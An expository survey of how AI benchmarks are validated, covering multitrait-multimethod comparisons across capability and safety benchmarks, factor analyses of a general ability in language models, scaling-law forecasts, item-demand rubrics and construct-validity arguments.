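In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter standard for tests of people. Tests of the same trait should correlate strongly even when they use different methods (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

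Campbell and Fiske's design measures every trait by every method. An evaluator might test reasoning and knowledge, each with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.8 but the two reasoning tests at only 0.4, the scores depend more on the format than on reasoning.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The study tested 53 models from 31 families, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion. They included closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark without worked examples.

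Benchmark builders rarely use comparable terms to define what they measure, so Desai and colleagues gave each benchmark one of 11 broad labels, based on its builders' description or on HELM's categories. They then compared the Spearman correlations between benchmarks with the same label to those between benchmarks with different labels.

They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, apparently because models failed to answer in the expected format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

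The table summarises the results for the remaining 48.

| Label | Example | How the model rankings behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Agreed with each other, but about as much with knowledge and comprehension |
| Knowledge | MMLU | Agreed with each other, but about as much with reasoning and comprehension |
| Comprehension | NarrativeQA | Not clearly distinct from reasoning or knowledge |
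| Summarisation | XSum | Distinct from the other capabilities |
| Refusing harmful requests | HarmBench | Often agreed weakly or not at all |
| Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | XSTest | Distinct, and opposed to refusal |
| Detecting unsafe text | Aegis | Often agreed weakly or not at all |
| Bias | BBQ | Often agreed weakly, and more with capability benchmarks than with each other |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Agreed more with capability benchmarks than with each other |
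| Privacy | ConfAIde | Correlated more with capability benchmarks than with each other, but negatively |
| Unsafe behaviour | WMDP | Correlated more with capability benchmarks than with each other, but negatively |

Capability benchmarks thus mostly passed the convergent test but failed the discriminant one. Many safety benchmarks failed even the convergent test. But a weak correlation does not prove that a safety benchmark is bad, because two bias tests may cover different kinds of unfair treatment, and a model can avoid one kind but not the other.

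### Checking the answers item by item

Rankings based on whole benchmarks don't show which questions each system got right. Desai and colleagues therefore fitted Rasch models to pairs of benchmarks, using the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. One version gave each system a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them, using the area under the ROC curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. If separate abilities hardly improve the prediction, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well.

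| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability describes models' scores on a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark at least as well as it describes their scores on two reasoning benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks clearly require two abilities, because a model that declines almost everything does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal.

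On multiple-choice benchmarks, Desai and colleagues allowed only five tokens of output, so most models could not write out any working. With that limit, a reasoning test may favour models that have already learned the answer, so the scores may not clearly separate reasoning from knowledge. The main results did hold separately for models released before and after October 2024.

Some labels also group benchmarks that conflict over what counts as a good score. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and lower accuracy counts as safer. A more knowledgeable model therefore tends to look less safe, which helps to explain the negative correlation. A model can also score low by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

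### When the format matters more than the concept

Several bias benchmarks report separate results for gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that gender and race results from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender results from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks all measured gender bias, a model's gender result on one should predict its gender result on another. The rankings seem to have depended more on the design of the test than on whether it tested for gender or race bias.

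They also compared scoring formats across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. In a regression, having the same format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as having the same label. When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the format effect grew and the label effect vanished.

That last result is weak evidence about judges, however, because all the judge-scored benchmarks in this comparison test refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. Dividing the benchmarks by whether a judge scores them is therefore nearly the same as separating refusal from everything else. The exception, a multiple-choice version of a refusal test, is more informative because it grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the free-response refusal tests. But one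 case is not enough to show how large the effect is, and choosing the safer of two answers may be a different skill from declining a request.

### What BBQ measures

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one of its items, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

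Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's accuracy score belongs with bias benchmarks. Ignoring signs, they subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ behaved more like a reasoning test. They repeated the calculation for OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, comparing three capability labels with its existing one. The differences were between −0.62 and −0.52, which strongly favoured the existing label.

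The calculation compares BBQ with the other bias benchmarks as a group, whose rankings often differ, so almost any capability label might have fitted BBQ better. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank models so similarly that the result cannot show that BBQ depends on reasoning in particular. Models may score well on BBQ because they are stronger in general. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general strength from the correlations, but they suggest subtracting the largest common component from every benchmark before comparing what is left.

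## Finding the abilities behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks were designed to test different things. To find out why, researchers look for the smallest number of underlying quantities that could have produced a large table of scores. Their main method, factor analysis, comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explains this. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or only a summary of the scores, and researchers have now begun to have the same disagreement about language models.

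### Factors and principal components

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, after the analyst rescales every test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The list f gives the model's level on each factor. L contains the loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each test. The term e covers whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions or luck. The analyst observes only x and has to estimate the rest from the correlations between tests.

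Suppose three tests depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. An analyst who knows only these correlations can recover the loadings. For the first test, 0.72 · 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, which is 0.9 squared. A squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor, so the factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 36% of the variance in the three tests, or about 60% on average.

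Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It has no error term, so in the example the first component absorbs some of the errors and accounts for 72% of the variance instead of 60%. Its correlation with the third test is 0.77, although that test's loading on the factor is only 0.6. As Kearns explains, using PCA amounts to assuming that quirks of wording and format never distort a score.

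Published percentages are hard to compare because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of the common variance, the part that all the factors together account for. In the example, the factor accounts for 60% of the total variance but 100% of the common variance.

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data of the same size. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis supports up to three. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that kept eight factors using a more lenient rule.

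With several factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually choose a set in which each test depends mainly on one factor, a step called rotation. They then name the factors by looking at the tests, so a name such as "reasoning" is an interpretation, not a result of the calculation.

Factors also describe only differences between models. If every model in the sample could count to ten, counting would not appear as a factor, no matter how many tests required it.

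### Three abilities or one?

*AI Cartography* (2026) notes that many leaderboards are built as if each benchmark measured a separate, unrelated ability. Strong correlations between benchmarks rule this out, but they don't show how many abilities the benchmarks share.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The table shows the tasks with the highest loadings, which can exceed 1 when factors are correlated. The last two columns show how the factors correlate with the logarithm of model size and with whether developers had tuned the model to follow instructions.

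| Factor | Tasks with the highest loadings | Size | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarising BBC articles (0.91), HellaSwag (0.88), NarrativeQA (0.86) | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | Predicting the next word in tweets (1.00), in international English (0.90) and in a large mixed collection of texts (0.88) | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | TruthfulQA (1.03), BBQ (1.01), GSM8K (0.96) | 0.51 | 0.44 |

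Instruction-tuned models tended to reason better and predict ordinary text worse, which would be hard to explain with a single ability. BBQ, a bias benchmark, loaded highly on reasoning, which agrees with Desai and colleagues' later finding that it behaves like a reasoning test.

The evidence for a separate reasoning ability is weaker than the table suggests. Two OpenAI models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. They account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly separate these two from the other models. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues got nearly the same factors with a Bayesian method that is better suited to small samples, but they used the same 29 models.

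Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-copies, because including them would have counted the same evidence many times. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests.

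They expected to find four abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model has a general factor that affects all 12 tests and accounts for 65.6% of the total variance, and a smaller factor for reading and subject knowledge. To get an acceptable fit, they also had to let three pairs of tests share variance that these factors don't explain.

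Part of the general factor's strength probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 consist of questions from MMLU. The three tests of subject knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, and the tests on European and American history correlate at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated the factor. They also call the factor general ability, not intelligence, because a model might score well by using knowledge and skills from its training without being able to handle anything new.

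The general factor is at least as strong among newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed results from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

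These studies don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding of three factors. HELM's next-word prediction tasks measure an ability that most leaderboards don't test, so those leaderboards cannot reveal a separate factor for it. Also, only some of the 29 models had been tuned to follow instructions.

### Forecasting from components

For some purposes, a component only has to predict other results, and what it represents doesn't matter. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%.

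An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from the computation used in training. It works best within one family, because developers differ in how much performance they get from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues split the prediction into two steps:

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

accuracy ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S is a model's position on the three components and C is its training computation. θ and ν differ between families, while β and α depend only on the task being predicted. σ is the sigmoid also used in Epoch AI's single capability scale. Within each family, log C accounted for over 90% of the variation in the first component. But forecasting a new task requires only the second step, so the method also works for commercial models whose training computation is secret.

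To test the method, they fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. It accurately forecast performance on four BIG-bench tasks where scores had seemed to jump suddenly, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and two arithmetic tasks. For the arithmetic tasks, they used fewer weak models because the original set already included many near-perfect scores. They also published forecasts in May 2024, which proved accurate when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

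Ye and colleagues' neural network had often missed such jumps when its training records did not include them. The component method did better at least partly because it had many closely spaced models, some scoring slightly above chance, so it could fit the start of the rise.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. This success is more surprising because none of those benchmarks requires a long series of actions. But they held out only the top tenth of models, which was GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and GPT-4 alone for the other.

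Good forecasts do not show that the components are abilities, because any cause that makes scores rise together would allow them, as long as it affected later models in the same way.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns suspected that these general factors were mostly stand-ins for the number of parameters. The study used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest correlation was 0.93, between answering questions about a table of penguins and about coloured objects, and the lowest was 0.11, between judging sentences about sport and working out who is telling the truth.

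For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, then correlated the residuals between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Model size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but if it were the only cause, the remaining correlation would be close to zero. Some of that remaining correlation could still come from scale, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

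Kearns then compared four factor models, each with five factors. Two of them included a term that lets size influence the factors. Two used a logistic transformation of the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. For a score B and a chance level c, both between 0 and 1, the core of the transformation is

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

This stretches differences near chance and near a perfect score. On a task with two options, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as much as one from 75% to 92%.

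In the table, RMSEA measures error in the fit. Lower is better, and values up to 0.10 are usually acceptable. Kearns did not report how the variance was divided in the second model.

| Scores | Size term | Largest factors, as shares of common variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Untransformed | Yes | – | 0.089 |
| Logistic | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
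| Logistic | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

In the model with neither change, one factor accounts for 72% of the common variance. With both changes, three factors replace it. The largest loads highly on simple counting and parsing tasks, such as counting objects in a list. The second is strongest on tasks that need an intuitive grasp of meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and the smallest is strongest on tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by leaving size out.

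The results do not support that conclusion. Adding the size term to the logistic transformation hardly changes how the variance is divided, so the dominant factor seems to depend on the scale of the scores.

The size term did improve two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. This is evidence that larger language models tend to have higher levels on the factors, but not that a factor is just size. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor in the simplest statistical model, and only about 25% among the language models Ilić and Gignac studied.

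The split into three factors also does not rule out a general ability. All three correlate with size (R² between 0.38 and 0.55), so they probably correlate with one another. A factor analysis of the factors themselves might find a general factor behind them.

Kearns also tested how well the combined model predicts scores on a task left out of the analysis. The test left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. It used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted task to relate those abilities to scores on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the combined model, 1.473 for PCA and 3.561 for size alone.

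The difference between errors of 1.156 and 1.473 is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of it comes from one task, working out when a person was free. Without that task, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The test that Kearns used does not account for both methods predicting the same tasks. Comparing them task by task is more sensitive, but the difference is still not significant (p of about 0.18). The large errors when predicting from size alone are more informative, because they show that scores on other tasks contain useful information that parameter counts do not.

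Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data, from July 2026, covered 421 configurations, with some models appearing several times under different reasoning settings. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Parallel analysis again supported one factor. Zhu still extracted three to see how the variance would divide. The largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on it. Removing the trend over time from every benchmark lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, so most of its dominance remained.

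Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require using tools over many steps, but they did not form a factor of their own. Three factors still predicted scores on a work benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did. The squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. Zhu found a similar advantage on the other eight benchmarks, but on the work benchmarks one factor predicted better when the method was based on decision trees. This is modest evidence that a single factor can dominate the scores and still miss some differences between models. The result is also less certain than it would be with 96 separate models, because different settings of the same model are not independent.

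### Separating the explanations

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes three possible causes of a strong general factor: a mechanism that the models share, such as their architecture; overlapping training data; and the tendency of later models to be better at everything. The factor could also arise because the tests are too similar.

A general factor can appear even without a general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each mental test draws on a sample of many small skills. Suppose these skills are independent and equally important, and each test uses a random 60% of them. Any two tests then correlate at about 0.6, because about 60% of the skills used in one are also used in the other. Factor analysis would find one strong factor, although the models have no single ability that corresponds to it.

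To test whether scale causes scores on different benchmarks to rise together, researchers could compare models trained with the same amount of computation. If the scores of these models were no longer correlated, scale would be enough to explain the pattern. Within families, the first component is closely related to computation, which suggests that scale matters a great deal. But families differ in how much they gain from the same computation, so scale cannot explain all the differences between models. Scale could also produce a general ability, in which case the two explanations would be compatible.

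Shared training data could have a similar effect, since a model trained on more of the web learns more history and more mathematics. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with extra text on one subject and checking whether scores on other subjects also rise. Unequal practice for particular tests is a less likely cause of the general factor. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same practice before each test, benchmarks agreed more closely, so unequal practice had been reducing the agreement.

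If the tests are too alike, adding very different ones should weaken the factor. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test that involves working out the missing figure in a grid. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models may also have had trouble seeing the figures rather than reasoning about them, since they generally did better on tests in text form.

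Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened as models specialised in reasoning have appeared. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and even unrelated scores would give a large first component in such a small sample. Zhu and Haznitrama and colleagues both analysed larger sets of recent models and still found a strong general factor.

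The case for a general ability would be much stronger if, among models of equal scale, those that scored higher on one test also scored higher on tests with different formats and subjects. Evidence that training on one kind of task improves performance on others would also help. Wei and colleagues found some transfer of this kind when tuning FLAN on other tasks raised its inference scores. But a gain on one held-out family of tasks is not evidence of an ability that affects every kind of task.

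### Rating what each item demands

Factor analysis infers abilities from a particular group of models, so adding or removing models can change the factors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the test items instead. Its 18 rubrics rate how much an item demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it contains. Ten simple additions take more work than one, for example, but do not require better arithmetic.

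In one well-known item, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This item might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against human ratings.

They then tested 15 language models on the items. For each model and each rubric, they plotted how often the model succeeded at each level of demand and used the curve to estimate its ability. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Adding other models to the study would not change this model's ability profile, but it could change the result of a factor analysis.

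The profiles suggest that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds improved most in models trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new item correctly. Their predictions were better than those of methods that used the items' text without the ratings, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

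Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark tests what its builders intended. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lacked items at some levels of the intended ability or also required other abilities. For instance, a reasoning test full of specialist vocabulary would partly measure knowledge.

People chose the 18 scales, and accurate predictions do not prove that the scales correspond to separate abilities inside a model. The demands are moderately correlated across items. When an item requires both difficult reasoning and specialist knowledge, a wrong answer alone does not show which the model lacked. Items that require a lot of one and little of the other are therefore especially useful for telling the two apart.

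## Arguing from a benchmark score to a skill

Factor analysis and ratings of what test items require help to interpret scores, but neither settles whether a system that scores 90 on an inference benchmark can tell what follows from a text. Showing that it can requires an argument with several steps, and evidence for one step often does not support the next.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats it as a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. The same test can therefore support a modest conclusion and fail to support an ambitious one. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this approach to AI benchmarks and write it as

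M ∧ A → I

The measured score M and a set of assumptions A must together imply the conclusion I, so an evaluator who wants a stronger conclusion has to defend more assumptions.

### From these items to the skill

Suppose a system scores 90 on MultiNLI, and someone concludes that it has the skill of natural language inference. The argument might go as follows.

| Step | Conclusion | Evidence needed |
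|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system scored 90 on these items | Correct labels, and a scoring program that recognises correct answers |
| 2 | It would score about 90 on other items gathered in the same way | A large random sample of items that the developers did not train on or tune the system to |
| 3 | It would score about 90 on other inference datasets | Results on datasets gathered in other ways, and on other metrics |
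| 4 | It would do well outside the test, for example at checking summaries against reports | Results on real cases from that use, scored for the errors that matter there |
| 5 | It has the skill | A definition of the skill, tests that cover it and evidence against other explanations of the scores |

Step 2 is mostly statistical, and experiments with several datasets can support step 3. Step 5 also requires a judgement about whether the test fits the skill, and more data of the same kind cannot settle that. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from the ImageNet competition, which counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a system's five guesses. For a photo of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore got full marks. More photos would make the score more precise but would not show that a system can get full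 marks when four of its guesses are absurd.

### Good evidence for each step may not be enough

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how two sound results can fail to support a conclusion drawn from both. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from a product that searches a legal database. Neither result covers memos that omit an important case. If a fifth of the memos omit one, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos are defective.

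Some companies made a similar leap when they advertised legal research tools as free of made-up content on the grounds that the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later test by Magesh and colleagues, in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters produced such content in response to more than 17% of queries.

Combining two results can go wrong even when they concern the same systems and the same memos. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D a defect in its draft and Z a defect that remains after review. If review never adds a defect,

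P(Z | B) = P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B)

An evaluator may know P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, but know only the average share of defects that survive review. Suppose that a low-scoring system produces 40 defective drafts, all with made-up citations, and reviewers catch every one. A high-scoring system produces ten, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch five. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects overall, so 10% survive. Applying that average to each system predicts four surviving defects for the low-scoring system and one for the high-scoring system, but the actual numbers are zero and five.

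A law firm can avoid this problem by testing the whole procedure, including the review, on its own requests. In Reynolds's invented results, one of 200 reviewed memos about termination clauses is defective, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%, which is under its limit of 3%. For notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective. The firm could adopt the product for termination clauses only, without deciding whether the underlying model can reason about law. Step 4 therefore doesn't depend on step 5 or on the benchmark.

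### What "genuine skill" can mean

People who ask whether a system has a genuine skill may want to know whether it succeeds reliably over a wide range of cases, whether it uses the right process, or whether it learned the way people do. Tests across datasets provide much more evidence on some of these questions than on others.

They provide direct evidence of reliable success, since every new dataset widens the range of cases. But an average can stay the same while results on single items change a great deal. If δᵢ is the change in the score on item i after some alteration, and N is the number of items, Reynolds distinguishes

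net change = (1/N) · Σ δᵢ

instability = (1/N) · Σ |δᵢ|

If one item gains 0.2 and another loses 0.2, the net change is 0 and the instability is 0.2. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark items. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median net change was 0.7 percentage points in either direction, while the median instability was 6.8 points. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each item to judge reliability.

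Evidence about the process is less direct. A program that stores the answers to all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 would get every such sum right, whoever wrote the test, without carrying a digit. It would fail on three-digit numbers, but a bigger table would pass that test too. Success on a new dataset rules out only the processes that would have failed there. Failure can be more informative. BERT's errors on HANS, the set of items built to defeat shortcuts, showed that it was not using grammar consistently.

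In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) discusses a strict standard, proposed by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Researchers could look for such causes inside a model, but Freiesleben considers the results so far fragmentary and mostly limited to narrow behaviours.

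Language models add numbers using trigonometry, according to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark that Freiesleben cites. An evaluator therefore has to decide which processes count as right. Trigonometry seems acceptable if it gives correct sums for all the numbers that matter, but it is not how children learn to add.

### Learning as people learn

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, asks whether models learn language as efficiently as people and generalise it in the same way. Linzen estimates that people encounter fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, while T5, the leading model on SuperGLUE at the time, had trained on about 130 billion. A child in a poorer Western family, who hears around three million words a year, would need about 43,000 years to hear that many.

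Tests across datasets do not measure how much text a system was trained on. Two systems could get identical scores on 15 inference datasets even if one was trained on 50 million words and the other on 130 billion. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, but Linzen attributes the gain mainly to scale, since the two models had similar designs and training objectives.

Linzen also argues that people and models learn different things from the same examples. People would probably assume that grammar matters in any language task and find it hard to ignore. BERT's sensitivity to word order, however, varied widely with the random starting point of fine-tuning and the order of the examples.

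Children also see the world and act in it, so counting words may understate what they have to learn from. Linzen doubts that this extra experience could make up for such a large difference, and suggests testing the idea by training models on images as well as text.

Linzen proposed a leaderboard to reward human-like learning. All models would train on the same texts, which in some versions would total fewer than 100 million words. Experts would write the test items, and developers would not be allowed to fine-tune models on the benchmark. Each language would have its own training and test data, so tuning a method to English would not be enough to succeed.

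How much text a translation system was trained on matters little to somebody choosing one. It matters more for languages with little written text, and for scientists who want to use models to study how children learn.

### Can a suite represent general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite suite can represent general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that adding tasks to a benchmark would not make it general, just as adding rooms would not make the museum complete.

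Critics of GLUE and SuperGLUE object that the suites' builders chose tasks that colleagues found interesting and that were practical to use, rather than working from a theory of what language understanding involves. The suites cover only English, and GLUE has no task about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The suites also mix knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained and useful in any text, but knowledge of the world has no limit, so no list of questions can cover it.

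A finite sample of 1,000 voters can represent a much larger electorate because a pollster can define the electorate and draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so GLUE's builders could not draw a random sample of them, and no margin of error covers the tasks they left out. The lack of random sampling seems a more serious problem than the sample being finite.

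The objection is weaker against narrower claims. Raji and colleagues accept that a suite can show how well a model generalises across the tasks it includes. They recommend benchmarks for well-defined tasks, along with other methods such as analysing errors and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### Faults in 445 benchmark papers

Many narrower benchmarks also lack a complete argument from score to ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

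| Part of the argument | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 22% did not define what they measured, and 48% of the definitions given were contested |
| Choice of items | 12% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part |
| Realism | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Statistics | 84% compared results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
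| Validity | 47% gave no evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability |

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, but readers would have to find that evidence themselves before relying on the scores.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

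- Define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately.
- Measure only that ability, for instance by checking separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole task. The numbers in AIME problems suit people without calculators, so success on them may not carry over to more awkward numbers.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
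- Check for contamination and keep some items secret.
- Report the uncertainty of scores.
- Examine errors to see whether they reflect a lack of the ability or something else.
- Explain why the tasks and metrics are good measures of the ability.

They apply this list to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much each problem relies on each skill.

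### Testing an ability together with its neighbours

Freiesleben proposes that researchers define an ability partly by its relations to other abilities before they build a test. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a web of relations a nomological network in 1955. For reasoning, the procedure would have four stages:

1. State which tasks make up reasoning and how it should relate to other abilities. Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities. In the example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
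2. Build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Two independently built benchmarks for the same task should agree.
3. Combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, then check across many models whether it correlates with the other abilities as expected.
4. If it does not, revise the benchmarks or the network.

This procedure could expose a reasoning test that mostly measures something else. But models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, so reasoning scores would probably correlate with emotional intelligence scores, contrary to the prediction. The researchers would then have to decide whether the tests or the theory was wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but researchers who always blame the tests are not testing the theory. A theory of human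 abilities may also fit language models badly. Ilić and Gignac started from such a theory, and their model with four separate abilities failed.

*Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should state the theory of capability behind their tests, partly because AI systems often react to small, harmless changes in ways that theories of human testing do not predict.

### Replies to the critics

One reply is that benchmarks only need to compare systems. Rankings often carry over where scores do not, though less reliably for language models than for image classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore use ImageNet to conclude only which models are better, not how accurate they are. But a ranking cannot show whether even the best system is good enough to use.

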